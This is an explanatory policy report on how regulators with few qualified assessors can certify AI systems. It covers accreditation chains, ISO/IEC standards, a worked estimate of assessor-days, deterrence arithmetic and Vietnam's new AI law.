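# Assessing AI systems in countries with few qualified assessors: local rules, foreign rulebooks and what a small regulator can check

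## What it takes to check an AI system, and who is qualified to do it

Governments in many countries are writing rules that require companies to test AI systems, or to have an outside body certify them, before hospitals, banks and public offices use them. These rules depend on assessors, the people or bodies competent to judge whether an AI system meets a requirement. A country has thin assessor capacity when it has far fewer assessors than its current or proposed rules would need.

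A regulator with few qualified assessors can write its own rules to fit local conditions, but there may be nobody in the country who can check whether AI systems meet them. Or it can adopt a foreign rulebook (a set of laws, standards and procedures) and accept the judgements of foreign assessors, who may never have seen a local hospital or heard the local languages. It can also combine the two. For example, it might copy a foreign standard, accept foreign certificates for data security, and reserve its own assessors for questions that foreign assessors are unlikely to ask. To decide what to leave to foreign assessors, the regulator has to know what a check consists of and who can carry it out.

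### From a requirement to a recognised certificate

The general name for this work is conformity assessment. The joint vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO/IEC, 2020).

In a hypothetical example, a nurse in a hospital emergency department types a patient's complaint and vital signs into a triage tool, which proposes how soon a doctor should see the patient. A foreign company built the tool on a general-purpose language model that it licenses from another firm.

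Checking starts with a requirement. Suppose national law demands that the tool be accurate enough for emergency care and fair to all groups of patients. An assessor cannot test a requirement this general until a standard specifies which patient records to use, what counts as an error, how many urgent cases the tool may miss, and which documents the company must keep.

Someone then has to examine the tool, through testing, inspection or an audit. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing means determining a characteristic by following a procedure. A laboratory might run two thousand past cases through the tool and count the urgent patients it ranked too low. Inspection is an examination that can rest on professional judgement when the requirement is general. For example, an emergency physician might read a sample of the tool's advice and decide whether it is sound. An audit is a structured, independent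 examination of a specific system that produces documented findings, and it may draw on tests, interviews and records. "Audit" can also mean an examination of an organisation's management system, so a regulator who receives an "audit report" should first find out what the auditors examined.

AI researchers have added their own terms. A safety evaluation tests what a model or system does, including what harm it can cause. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses, for instance by describing a heart attack in local slang until the tool mistakes it for indigestion.

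If the results are good enough, an independent body can certify the tool, which means formally stating that it meets the requirements. This statement gives assurance, but ISO/IEC notes that it carries no legal guarantee of its own.

Accreditation gives a regulator a reason to trust a certifier it doesn't know. An accreditation body, usually one per country, formally confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial. The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA for biometric systems under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* presents the company as the first laboratory to hold such an accreditation, which the trade publication Biometric Update also reported.

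At the top of the chain, accreditors evaluate one another. A single organisation has run the worldwide arrangement for this since 1 January 2026, according to the International Accreditation Forum's (IAF) *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). The new organisation replaced the IAF and one other body. Regional groups in Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and the Arab world support the peer evaluations. When an accreditor passes, a regulator anywhere has grounds to accept certificates from the certifiers it accredits.

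Accreditors earn this recognition separately for each standard. Nigeria's accreditor joined the arrangement in 2025. According to IAF's *GA Resolutions*, its admission covered management systems for quality, environment, food safety and occupational safety, and the certification of persons. It did not cover AI, so an AI certificate under this accreditor did not gain the international backing that a food-safety certificate did. In the same resolutions, the accreditors of Kenya and South Africa extended their recognition to information security, the closest established field to AI management.

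Each link has its own standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, arranges them in five levels, from requirements on the product or organisation up to requirements on accreditors. Only the lowest level concerns the triage tool, and the rest govern the people who check it and the people who check them. The chain therefore gives a regulator reason to believe that a stranger did a test properly, but it does not extend what the test covered. If the laboratory drew its two thousand cases from a hospital in Rotterdam, accreditation will not show how the tool performs in a district hospital where malaria is the usual cause of fever.

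### Who counts as independent

The value of a check depends on who makes it. A triage company that examines its own tool does a first-party assessment, or self-assessment. A hospital that wants to buy the tool and examines it does a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both. The ISO/IEC examples of second parties include regulators who act on behalf of consumers.

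An assessment's category depends on who controls the work. If the company hires a consultant and directs the work, the assessment is still first-party, however well known the consultant is. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's accreditation body, explains that only an accredited third party may certify.

Independence rules reduce the number of people who can assess an AI system, and a small country can quickly run short of them. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, forbids a certifier to advise its own clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. India's accreditor, NABCB, reproduces this text and the general rules for certifiers in a checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under the general rules, anyone who has advised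 a client normally cannot audit that client for two years. If a country has only a dozen AI specialists, the company and the hospital may well have consulted half of them already.

### Checking procedures and checking behaviour

An assessor can examine how an organisation works or what its system does. In a procedural check of the triage company, the assessor would find out whether staff record errors, whether a named manager is responsible for risks, and whether anyone acts on complaints from nurses. In a behavioural check, the assessor would run patient cases through the tool and examine its output. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's policy brief for developing economies from the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls these procedural and substantive evaluations and recommends doing both where possible.

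It is easy to confuse certifying a company's management system with testing its product, and the mistake can do harm. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is procedural. When Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier for the standard, the announcement on IAF's site (2025) said that the standard covers policy, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool". NABCB's checklist requires every such certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The triage company could truthfully advertise its certificate even though no independent person had ever tried the tool on a patient record.

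There are still good arguments for procedural checks. One is that nobody can test software exhaustively. According to CEN-CENELEC, this is why assessment bodies under Europe's earlier medical-device rules expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for review. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen another route.

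In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that a one-time examination of a system that keeps learning, or whose workings are opaque, is inconclusive unless someone also assesses the organisation behind it. They are equally firm that high-risk AI needs both kinds of check, because a body accredited only for management systems has no competence to assess a technical system. Kuch and Kirmes had leaned further towards procedure in 2024, when they called management-system certification the only "trust anchor" available for complex models. Staff of an accreditation body wrote both articles, and they argue from how the technology works, without comparing the products of certified and uncertified companies. Their reasoning is persuasive on why a test result becomes outdated, but weaker as evidence that good procedures make a tool safe.

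Dias suggests that countries that cannot yet run behavioural tests start with organisational practices and professional expertise as a baseline. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not establish whether a triage tool misses heart attacks.

### Testing a model and testing the system around it

Behavioural tests also differ in whether they examine the model or the whole system. The model is the trained component, here the general-purpose language model. The system is everything the nurse uses: the model, the company's further training on patient notes, its standing instructions to the model, the filters and the screen. Dias writes that tests of models are more common but overlook risks those additions introduce. Tests of systems matter most in developing countries, where local firms often build on open models from elsewhere. Even if a foreign laboratory has shown that the model seldom explains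 how to make a poison, the regulator still does not know whether a local nursing abbreviation can push a patient two places down the queue.

Kuch and Kirmes match each part of an AI system to suitable checks. Applied to the triage tool, their scheme looks like this:

| Part | In the triage tool | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The company and how it manages risk | Management-system audit |
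| Dataset | Patient records for training and testing | Inspection, testing |
| Model | The language model after further training | Inspection, testing, validation (confirming that a claim is plausible for the intended use) |
| Software | The screen on which the nurse works | Inspection, testing |
| Hardware | The hospital's computers | Inspection, testing |
| Whole system | The tool as the hospital uses it | Product certification with continuing surveillance |

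A small regulator does not have to do the checks in every row itself. Foreign assessors can examine the company and the model where those are located, but the checks in the bottom row are hard to do from another country.

### Why a kettle is easier

Little of what makes a kettle easy to check is true of the triage tool. A kettle behaves much the same in every kitchen and leaves the factory in its final form. A technician can check it by comparing the reading on a calibrated thermometer with a number in a standard.

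The tool's acceptable error rate depends on where it is used. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients need urgent care. One version of the tool catches 49 of them but also wrongly marks 300 others as urgent. Another catches 45 and raises only 60 false alarms. A well-staffed city hospital might well prefer the first. In a clinic with one doctor, 300 false alarms could delay care for the patients who urgently need it. In 2025, a pilot scheme in Singapore paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers. Dias reports from the pilot that acceptable error rates also differ sharply between clinical uses and customer-service chatbots.

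The tool also changes after approval. The company may update the model, and nurses may learn to phrase complaints to get the answer they expect. Jacobs and colleagues warn that feedback from users can make a system more biased over time, in ways that checks designed for factory production may not detect. EU law requires a fresh assessment after a substantial modification, so an assessor also has to judge whether an update is substantial.

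Kuch and Kirmes found in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of bias in a dataset or of a model's robustness, and no threshold for an acceptable level of either. Standards have been slow to fill this gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites their delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. Without agreed measures and thresholds, an assessor must rely on judgement and be able to defend it against a company that knows its product far better. The lack of standards is therefore probably a greater problem in countries with few experienced assessors.

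### The skills one assessment needs

To check the triage tool's behaviour, a team needs someone who understands machine learning and can write the test code. It needs a statistician to say how many cases are enough, and an emergency physician to say which errors matter. A lawyer has to connect the findings to the legal requirement. People who speak the patients' languages must judge whether the tool interpreted the patients' words correctly. Dias adds social scientists, from anthropologists to economists, to assess how a system affects the people around it.

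Procedural checks call for a demanding mixture as well. ISO/IEC 42006, in the text that NABCB reproduce, concedes that the necessary competences are "potentially not present in one natural person" and lets a team share some of them. Each auditor must nevertheless have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of experience with AI;
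- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten audit days, or three management-system audits, within the past five years.

Most of these requirements also apply to the staff who review the audit report and those who hear appeals, so a certifier needs more qualified people than the team that visits the company. A team leader must also have learned under someone who has already conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, so a country with no such person needs outside help to produce its first leader. For up to two years after the 2025 publication of the standard that sets these requirements, experience of information-security audits may substitute. This gives countries with an established information-security trade a temporary way to qualify people.

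A small country may well have people with all of these skills, such as a statistician at the census office, a machine-learning engineer at a bank, a physician on a ward that is short of doctors and a lawyer at the data protection authority. But none of them has audited anything, and none can easily leave work for three weeks to examine a triage tool. The engineer may also have helped the hospital choose it. Dias, who interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America, reports that expensive training, few courses and the emigration of skilled people to better-paid jobs further limit the supply of assessors. One interviewee, whose account fits the other evidence, said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI.

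A certifier may not outsource an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another firm, but it may contract individual outside auditors and technical experts, including from abroad. A local certifier that can supply a physician and speakers of the relevant languages but has no engineer can therefore hire one for a few weeks.

Rich countries can also be short of qualified assessors. New Zealand shares an accreditor with Australia, and by September 2026 only four certifiers held that accreditor's approval for AI management systems, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026). Companies there can probably also use certifiers approved by other countries' accreditors, so the true supply is somewhat larger. Singapore's accreditor, SAC, is a full member of the new global organisation, which gives the country's certificates standing abroad,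 but Singapore still needs qualified people to do the assessments.

Even the European Union is short of qualified assessors. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices (assessment bodies that member states have designated under EU law), had warned of a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices. In 2026 Team-NB expected that designation for AI work might begin only in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to appoint the bodies and assess the devices before the rules apply in August 2028. Its members are paid for such assessments and have an interest in workable deadlines, but the EU also acknowledges in its amending regulation that member states were late in setting up their arrangements for conformity assessment. A small regulator that plans to rely on European certificates for its triage tools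 may have to wait as long as European hospitals do.

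## Estimating whether there are enough assessors for a proposed rule

Before adopting a rule, a regulator can work out whether the country has enough assessors to apply it by comparing the assessor-days the rule would require with the number the available assessors can work. An assessor-day is one day's work by one qualified person.

### The formula

Some of the demand for assessments recurs every year, because companies release new systems and change old ones. Systems already in use when the rule takes effect add a backlog that assessors have to clear only once.

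- Yearly demand = (new systems × days per assessment) + (changed systems × days per reassessment)
- Backlog = existing systems × days per assessment
- Yearly supply = assessors × days each can spend on assessments

If supply exceeds yearly demand, the spare days can go to the backlog. Dividing the backlog by the spare days per year gives the number of years it will take to clear. If there are no spare days, the backlog never clears.

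An invented country has six assessors who can each give 200 days a year, or 1,200 days in total. It has 150 high-risk systems, which are systems whose use places them under the law's strictest duties, such as the triage tool. Companies release 50 more each year and substantially change 45. A full assessment takes 40 days and a reassessment takes 15. The table compares the proposed rule with a reduced version, in which assessors fully assess only ten new systems a year and spend three days checking the documents of each of the others.

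| | Rule as proposed | Reduced rule |
|---|---|---|
| New systems | 50 × 40 = 2,000 days | (10 × 40) + (40 × 3) = 520 days |
| Changed systems | 45 × 15 = 675 days | 45 × 5 = 225 days |
| Yearly demand | 2,675 days | 745 days |
| Yearly supply | 1,200 days | 1,200 days |
| Balance | 1,475 days short | 455 days spare |
| Backlog | 150 × 40 = 6,000 days | 150 × 3 = 450 days |

Under the proposed rule, the assessors could do less than half of each year's new work and would never reach the 6,000-day backlog. The country would need 14 assessors to keep up with new and changed systems, and 20 to also clear the backlog within five years. Under the reduced rule, six assessors could keep up and check the documents of all 150 existing systems in the first year, with five days left over.

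The reduced rule will eventually require more of the assessors' time than is available, because the number of systems in use keeps growing. The 45 changed systems are 30% of the original 150. If the same share changes every year and no system is retired, reassessments will take 75 more days each year, and demand will exceed supply in the eighth year.

A country can also have enough assessors in total but too few with a particular skill. If each full assessment needs ten days from a statistician and the country has only one, it can complete at most 20 a year, however many lawyers it hires. The regulator should repeat the calculation for each scarce profession.

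### What each cut gives up

The largest saving comes from the 40 new systems that get only a document check, so no independent person runs them. In three days, an assessor could notice that the triage company has no test results for children. But if the tool misses heart attacks that patients describe in local slang, and the company never tested for this, the documents will not show it.

The regulator also has to choose the ten systems for full assessment before anyone has examined them. It must rely on what companies disclose, so a company that plays down its tool's influence on doctors may avoid full assessment. Choosing two of the ten at random would give the regulator some idea of how often it misjudges which systems need full assessment.

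A five-day reassessment leaves time to read about a change and repeat a fixed set of tests, but little time to look for new faults elsewhere in the system. Five days is an eighth of the time for a full assessment. Certifiers of AI management systems spend a third as long on yearly follow-up audits as on the first audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The proposed rule's 15 days are close to that proportion, at slightly more than a third of a full assessment.

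The 150 existing systems lose the most scrutiny. They already affect patients and applicants, yet assessors would only read their documents once. A system that never changed substantially might never be independently tested.

A rule can also reduce the demand for assessors by letting companies assess their own systems. The EU AI Act does this for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including those in education, employment and law enforcement. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, providers of these systems must follow an internal procedure that involves no notified body. These systems therefore drop out of the formula, but the authorities are left to discover faults after release.

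### Counting the systems

Governments seldom know how many AI systems they would have to assess. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States* (Smart, 2024) analysed 234 public algorithms in the region. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) listed 772 public-sector AI systems in 25 Latin American and Caribbean countries and territories, 730 of them active. The project behind that report, Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, had documented more than 1,000 systems in 27 countries by March 2026.

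These totals do not show how fast the number of systems is growing, because researchers find more when they search harder. Colombia accounts for 259 of the 772 systems and Peru for 39. The team works in Bogotá, which may explain part of the difference.

Colombia's figures are more useful for estimating how many new systems arrive each year. Gutiérrez and colleagues found that its public bodies introduced an average of 55 automated decision-making systems a year between 2020 and 2022, after which the pace slowed. About 63% of the Colombian systems on their list use AI, and the rest automate routine steps without it. If the same share applied in those years, public bodies alone introduced about 35 new AI systems a year. The invented country's 50 a year, public and private, is therefore plausible for a middle-sized economy.

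A regulator has to correct inventories of this kind because they leave out private hospitals, banks and employers, and include systems that few laws would treat as high-risk, such as the virtual assistant of Bogotá's water company.

Asking companies may not give a full count of AI systems either. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, which had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business units to tell them which systems to examine. A regulator that surveys ministries, hospitals and banks should treat the count they report as a minimum.

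### Days and costs per assessment

The most reliable published times are for audits of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 sets them according to how many people in an organisation work on AI and what they do, and Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* reproduces the table. A developer with up to ten such people needs 3.5 auditor-days, and an organisation with 126 to 175 such people and several roles needs 17.5, before certifiers adjust for complexity. A regulator whose rule requires management-system certificates can use these figures directly in the formula, but they include no time for testing a product.

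Published prices exist for assessments of individual systems, but there are hardly any records of how long they take. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what the British certifier BSI intends to charge for third-party assessment under the EU AI Act. The application fee starts at EUR 6,535. BSI sets a minimum of three days for examining a system's technical documentation, data and models, at EUR 4,356 a day, and an audit of the company's quality system costs EUR 2,390 a day. A company that needed the three-day minimum and five days of quality-system audit would pay about EUR 31,600, before annual fees. BSI was still waiting for designation as a notified body when it issued the list. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no body had been designated by early 2026, so nobody could yet say how long these assessments take in practice.

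Other figures can be mistaken for assessor-days. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) reports that AstraZeneca's audit in late 2021 lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of the company's own employees' time, or 250 eight-hour days, on top of what it paid the auditors. The audit was fairly light and included no technical tests of models, and the researchers offer the number only as a rough indication. An Oxford-AstraZeneca studentship funded one of the researchers.

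Reviews of medical devices in Europe take far more calendar time. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises a European Commission survey from August 2025. For reviews of both the quality system and the product, 60% of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months and another 29% take 19 to 24. On average, the manufacturer accounts for 58% of that time. A notified body also works on many files at once, so a regulator that entered 15 months into the formula would greatly overestimate the labour. These figures are more useful for telling companies how long they may wait.

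The figure of 40 days in the invented case is an assumption that none of these sources directly supports. It allows eight days each for an engineer, a statistician, a physician, a lawyer and a language specialist. The regulator could get a better estimate by running two or three trial assessments and recording everyone's hours.

A rough estimate may be enough to reject a rule. In the invented case, reassessments use 675 of the 1,200 days and leave 525 for the 50 new systems, or 10.5 days each. The proposed rule fails unless a full assessment takes about a quarter of the assumed time. The reduced rule is more sensitive to errors in the estimate. If a document check took six days instead of three, the assessors could still keep up with new work, but getting through the existing systems would take nearly three years instead of one.

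Money estimates vary even more, partly because they cover different costs:

- **Certifying one system.** A study for the European Commission in 2021 put this at EUR 16,800 to 23,000. Critics called the official estimates too low.
- **Preparing the company.** The think tank CEPS (2021) estimated that a new quality-management system would cost a provider EUR 193,000 to 330,000, plus EUR 71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has one would pay less.
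- **Auditing a frontier AI company**, which builds the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest of four levels of assurance and $1 million or more for the next, "with very high uncertainty".
- **Computing.** Dias cites a Stanford evaluation of 30 language models that cost $38,001 in access fees and used about 19,500 hours of specialised processor time. One triage tool would need far less.

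The regulator should also allow time for work before the first assessment. Dias reports that mapping risks and then designing and applying tests can take several months or more, and longer if assessors have to adapt foreign tests to local conditions.

A regulator can also use prices to estimate what it would cost to fill the gap with assessors from abroad. The 1,475 missing days in the invented case would cost about EUR 6.4 million a year at BSI's daily rate for technical documentation.

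### How many audits exist

The number of completed audits gives a rough idea of how much experience a regulator can draw on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked for published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, and they contrast this with the 234 public algorithms that Smart analysed in Latin America alone.

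They counted a study as an audit only if the system was in use or close to it, and if the auditors examined its training data, the model's behaviour or the system's effects. They left out journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and surveys of a country's readiness for AI. Roughly ten to fifteen cases meet their strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

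The total depends on how one counts the lighter studies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard name six published audits, three in Latin America and three of commercial face and speech recognition services in India. They also mention a Chilean university laboratory that assessed more than a dozen public systems, and thirteen light assessments by their own organisation, Eticas. Counting each of those systems separately would bring the total well above twenty.

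The paper does not describe a search procedure, so its count may omit reports in local languages. The count also excludes work that governments keep confidential, and two of Eticas's own audits remain unreleased. The figure therefore understates how much auditing has taken place.

The two numbers also do not form a rate, because the 234 algorithms all belong to the public sector of one region, while the audits come from several regions and include private services. The inventory used here is old, and the gap looks wider with the newer ones.

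Both authors work for an organisation that sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. They want funders to require more audits, and they argue that the shortage is of funding rather than skills. They have an interest in a low count, but a critic could easily refute it by listing audits they missed, and even sixty audits would be few compared with the 772 systems in the 2025 inventory. A regulator can reasonably assume that most of its first assessors will never have audited an AI system, and should allow extra days for their early cases.

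The number of certifiers is an equally poor guide to supply. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers 41 European notified bodies. By the end of 2025, two of them had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the current rules, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. Even with dozens of these bodies, a queue formed. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that by February 2025 manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications for medical devices, and the bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications.

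A small regulator can estimate the supply side of the formula better by counting the days assessors are available than by counting organisations. It can list by name the people who would do the work and ask their employers how many days a year they would release them. It should then subtract the days on which a conflict of interest would rule them out.

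## Recognising a rule that cannot be enforced

A government may adopt a rule even though it has too few assessors to do the work the rule requires. Companies, assessors and officials usually adjust to the shortage in one of four ways. Each leaves signs that a journalist, a state auditor or the regulator can look for.

### Four failures and their signs

When companies ignore the rule, the official register is much shorter than the list of systems people can see in use. If researchers find 150 high-risk systems in tenders and news reports, but companies have registered only 12, most of the others are probably in breach. Companies may also tailor their descriptions to keep systems just outside the legal definition, so a regulator should count claimed exemptions too.

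Assessors may approve systems without examining them. When they do, almost every application succeeds, and reports on different systems share whole paragraphs. Dividing the assessors' available time by the number of systems they certified can also expose the problem. If the six assessors in the invented country certified all 50 new systems in a year, they had only 10.5 days for each, even if their reports describe longer examinations.

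Another sign is a cluster of results just inside the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found such a cluster in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When the researchers took their own measurements, the results were often above the limit. They then ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a common fund and subject to rechecks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

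When honest assessors have too little time, applications arrive faster than they can decide them. The resulting queue keeps useful systems out of hospitals along with dangerous ones, and some suppliers stop applying. This happens in wealthy places too, as Europe's queue for medical-device certificates shows. Governments under pressure tend to respond by issuing temporary permits or extending deadlines.

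Officials may also enforce the rule selectively, penalising a narrow group, such as foreign companies or a minister's critics, while taking no action over similar breaches in government agencies. Any regulator with few inspectors has to choose whom to inspect, and choosing by risk is sensible, but it should publish its criteria in advance and its reasons afterwards. If it also inspects a few systems at random, it can check whether the companies it targets break the rule more often than others.

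If a minister orders assessors to clear the backlog by December but hires nobody to help, they will probably do it by reading less, which replaces the delay with less thorough assessments.

### What it costs to break the rule

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking a rule as a decision that depends partly on the expected penalty. For a company that skips an AI assessment, the calculation is:

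- Expected yearly penalty = chance of inspection × chance that the inspection finds the breach × fine

With a 2% chance of inspection, a 50% chance that inspectors find the breach and a $100,000 fine, the expected penalty is $1,000 a year. If compliance costs $40,000 a year, a company that cares only about money will ignore the rule.

Changing one number rarely solves the problem. The fine would have to rise to $4 million, or the regulator would have to inspect 80% of companies every year. Perfect inspections would only double the expected penalty to $2,000. Even if compliance were a one-time cost of $40,000, a company that ignored the rule for ten years would have about a 10% chance of getting caught and an expected fine of roughly $9,600. Judges may also hesitate to impose a very large fine, small companies cannot pay it, and a foreign company with no assets in the country may not try to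 pay.

Fines are only one cost of breaking a rule. The next table adds three others, with invented amounts.

| Consequence of not complying | Assumption | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 2% × 50% × $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Customers leave after the regulator publishes the breach | 2% × 50% × $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm leads to more compensation claims | Chance of a $500,000 claim rises from 2% to 4% | $10,000 |
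| A buyer asks for test results and rejects the company | 30% × $150,000 in lost profit | $45,000 |
| Total | | $61,000 |

Complying now costs less than breaking the rule, mainly because of the buyer. Publishing breaches increases the effect of each inspection, but it can damage a company's reputation only after an inspection, and inspections are rare. Liability works without inspectors, but injured people have to know what harmed them. A patient who waited too long with a heart attack may never learn that software ranked her case as minor.

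Buyers can ask every supplier for evidence without taking any of the regulator's time. But if buyers cannot judge the evidence, suppliers may just pay for convincing paperwork. Suppose a consultant sells a convincing file for $5,000. The company keeps the contract and still faces the other $16,000 in expected costs, so imitating compliance costs it $21,000, compared with $40,000 for real compliance. The hospital could guard against this by testing the tool on some of its own patient cases before signing.

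A small market can also make a rule unenforceable. If a foreign company earns only $30,000 a year in a country, no penalty will make it spend $40,000 a year on compliance there. It will leave, or stay and hope that nobody checks. A small country may gain more by reducing the cost of compliance than by raising penalties, for example by accepting documents the company has already prepared for a larger market.

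Not all companies calculate this way. Some obey a rule because it is the law, and others overestimate the risk of getting caught. The arithmetic is still a useful warning to a regulator that plans to rely on fines alone.

### Vietnam's assessments before release

Vietnam shows how these problems can arise in a new AI regime. Its National Assembly passed Law 134/2025 on artificial intelligence in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Decree 142/2026 added procedures from 1 May. Decision 33/2026, in force since 15 August, lists the high-risk systems.

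Article 13 of the law requires a conformity assessment before anyone puts a high-risk system into service, and again after significant changes. In the translation by the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), there are two routes:

- **Certification.** For systems on a mandatory list, a registered or recognised assessment body must do the assessment.
- **Self-assessment.** For other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body.

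Decision 33 assigns each type of system to a route. The appendix in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an English translation, divides the 46 entries as follows:

| Sector | Entries | Certification | Self-assessment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
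| Banking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Transport | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 46 | 6 | 40 |

The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners gives the same number of entries for each sector in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The government's Vietnamese summary, *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, 2026), also names the six sectors and the 31 transport entries but omits the columns that assign the routes. The split of six and 40 therefore relies on one translation, and a company should check its own entry in the Vietnamese appendix.

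Four of the six entries for certification concern ethnic and religious policy. They cover software that makes the final decision on who receives benefits, stops payments on suspicion of fraud, carries out budget allocations, or infers people's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. The other two cover robots that treat patients without a professional confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification for civil cases in the public interest.

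The AI law lets providers assess their own self-driving vehicles and software that keeps aircraft apart without a controller's approval, but other laws also apply. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, products that contain AI must also meet the standards and technical regulations of their sector, and authorities may demand an independent assessment of a high-risk system. Aviation has its own design approval, called type certification, and two entries in Decision 33 exclude conventional autopilots and collision-avoidance systems that already have it.

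These sector rules probably prevent some of the worst outcomes, but a regulator still has to find out what they cover. An inspection of a vehicle's brakes and lights, for example, does not show whether its driving software recognises a motorbike in heavy rain.

#### What the list leaves out

Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems is narrow. Both healthcare entries concern robots, so a triage tool that only ranks patients would apparently not count as high-risk. Hiring software is also missing. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), none of the stricter duties apply to systems outside the list.

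Many entries also apply only if no person reviews the result. An automated lending system leaves the list if a credit officer independently approves each loan. This could lead banks to add useful human review, or to have an officer approve 400 loans a day without examining them. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, by Nam Dương, explains that the provider classifies its own system and is responsible for the accuracy of that classification, so the regulator may not know which kind of review a bank has until somebody visits it.

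A short certification list is still a reasonable choice for a country with few assessors. It limits how many assessments need an independent body, although a single entry could cover many systems.

#### What was missing in 2026

In mid-2026 Vietnam lacked a filing portal, known assessment bodies and a published assessment method. Only the portal has clearly arrived.

Viet An Law reports that companies with systems already in use had to file a notice and a transition plan on the portal by 30 June. But on 5 June the portal did not exist and the government had announced no other way to file, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The portal opened on 28 August, according to the government's news site (*Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo chính thức vận hành*, 2026). A company could therefore miss the deadline without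 meaning to avoid the law, so a low number of early filings would be poor evidence that companies ignored it.

In May, VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) warned that nobody could tell which organisations were licensed to assess AI systems. Vietnam does not appear to have announced a registered body since then, although one could exist unnoticed.

Assessment methods also seem to be missing. A February draft of the decree called for technical tests and document checks, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins still listed guidance on them as pending. Vietnam has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, according to VietQ's *Chuẩn hóa hệ thống quản lý AI* (2026), but this management standard contains no test for software that decides who receives a benefit.

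The gap will matter soon, because owners of existing systems in five of the six certification entries have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and owners of treatment robots have until 1 September. State bodies probably run most of the systems in the five entries with the March deadline. If no assessor is ready, the ministry in charge will have to stop other agencies' software, accept hurried certificates or extend the deadline. The portal is supposed to publish assessment results, so outsiders may be able to see which it does.

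When a provider notifies the ministry of a medium-risk or high-risk system, the portal automatically generates an identification code. The code shows only that the provider submitted a form, so a hospital that sees it on a sales brochure should not mistake it for an approval.

#### What a Vietnamese company risks

The size of the fine in the deterrence formula is uncertain. The law leaves the Government to set penalties, and *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by the compliance software seller AesirX, reports that the decree contains no schedule of fines. Another decree could set fines.

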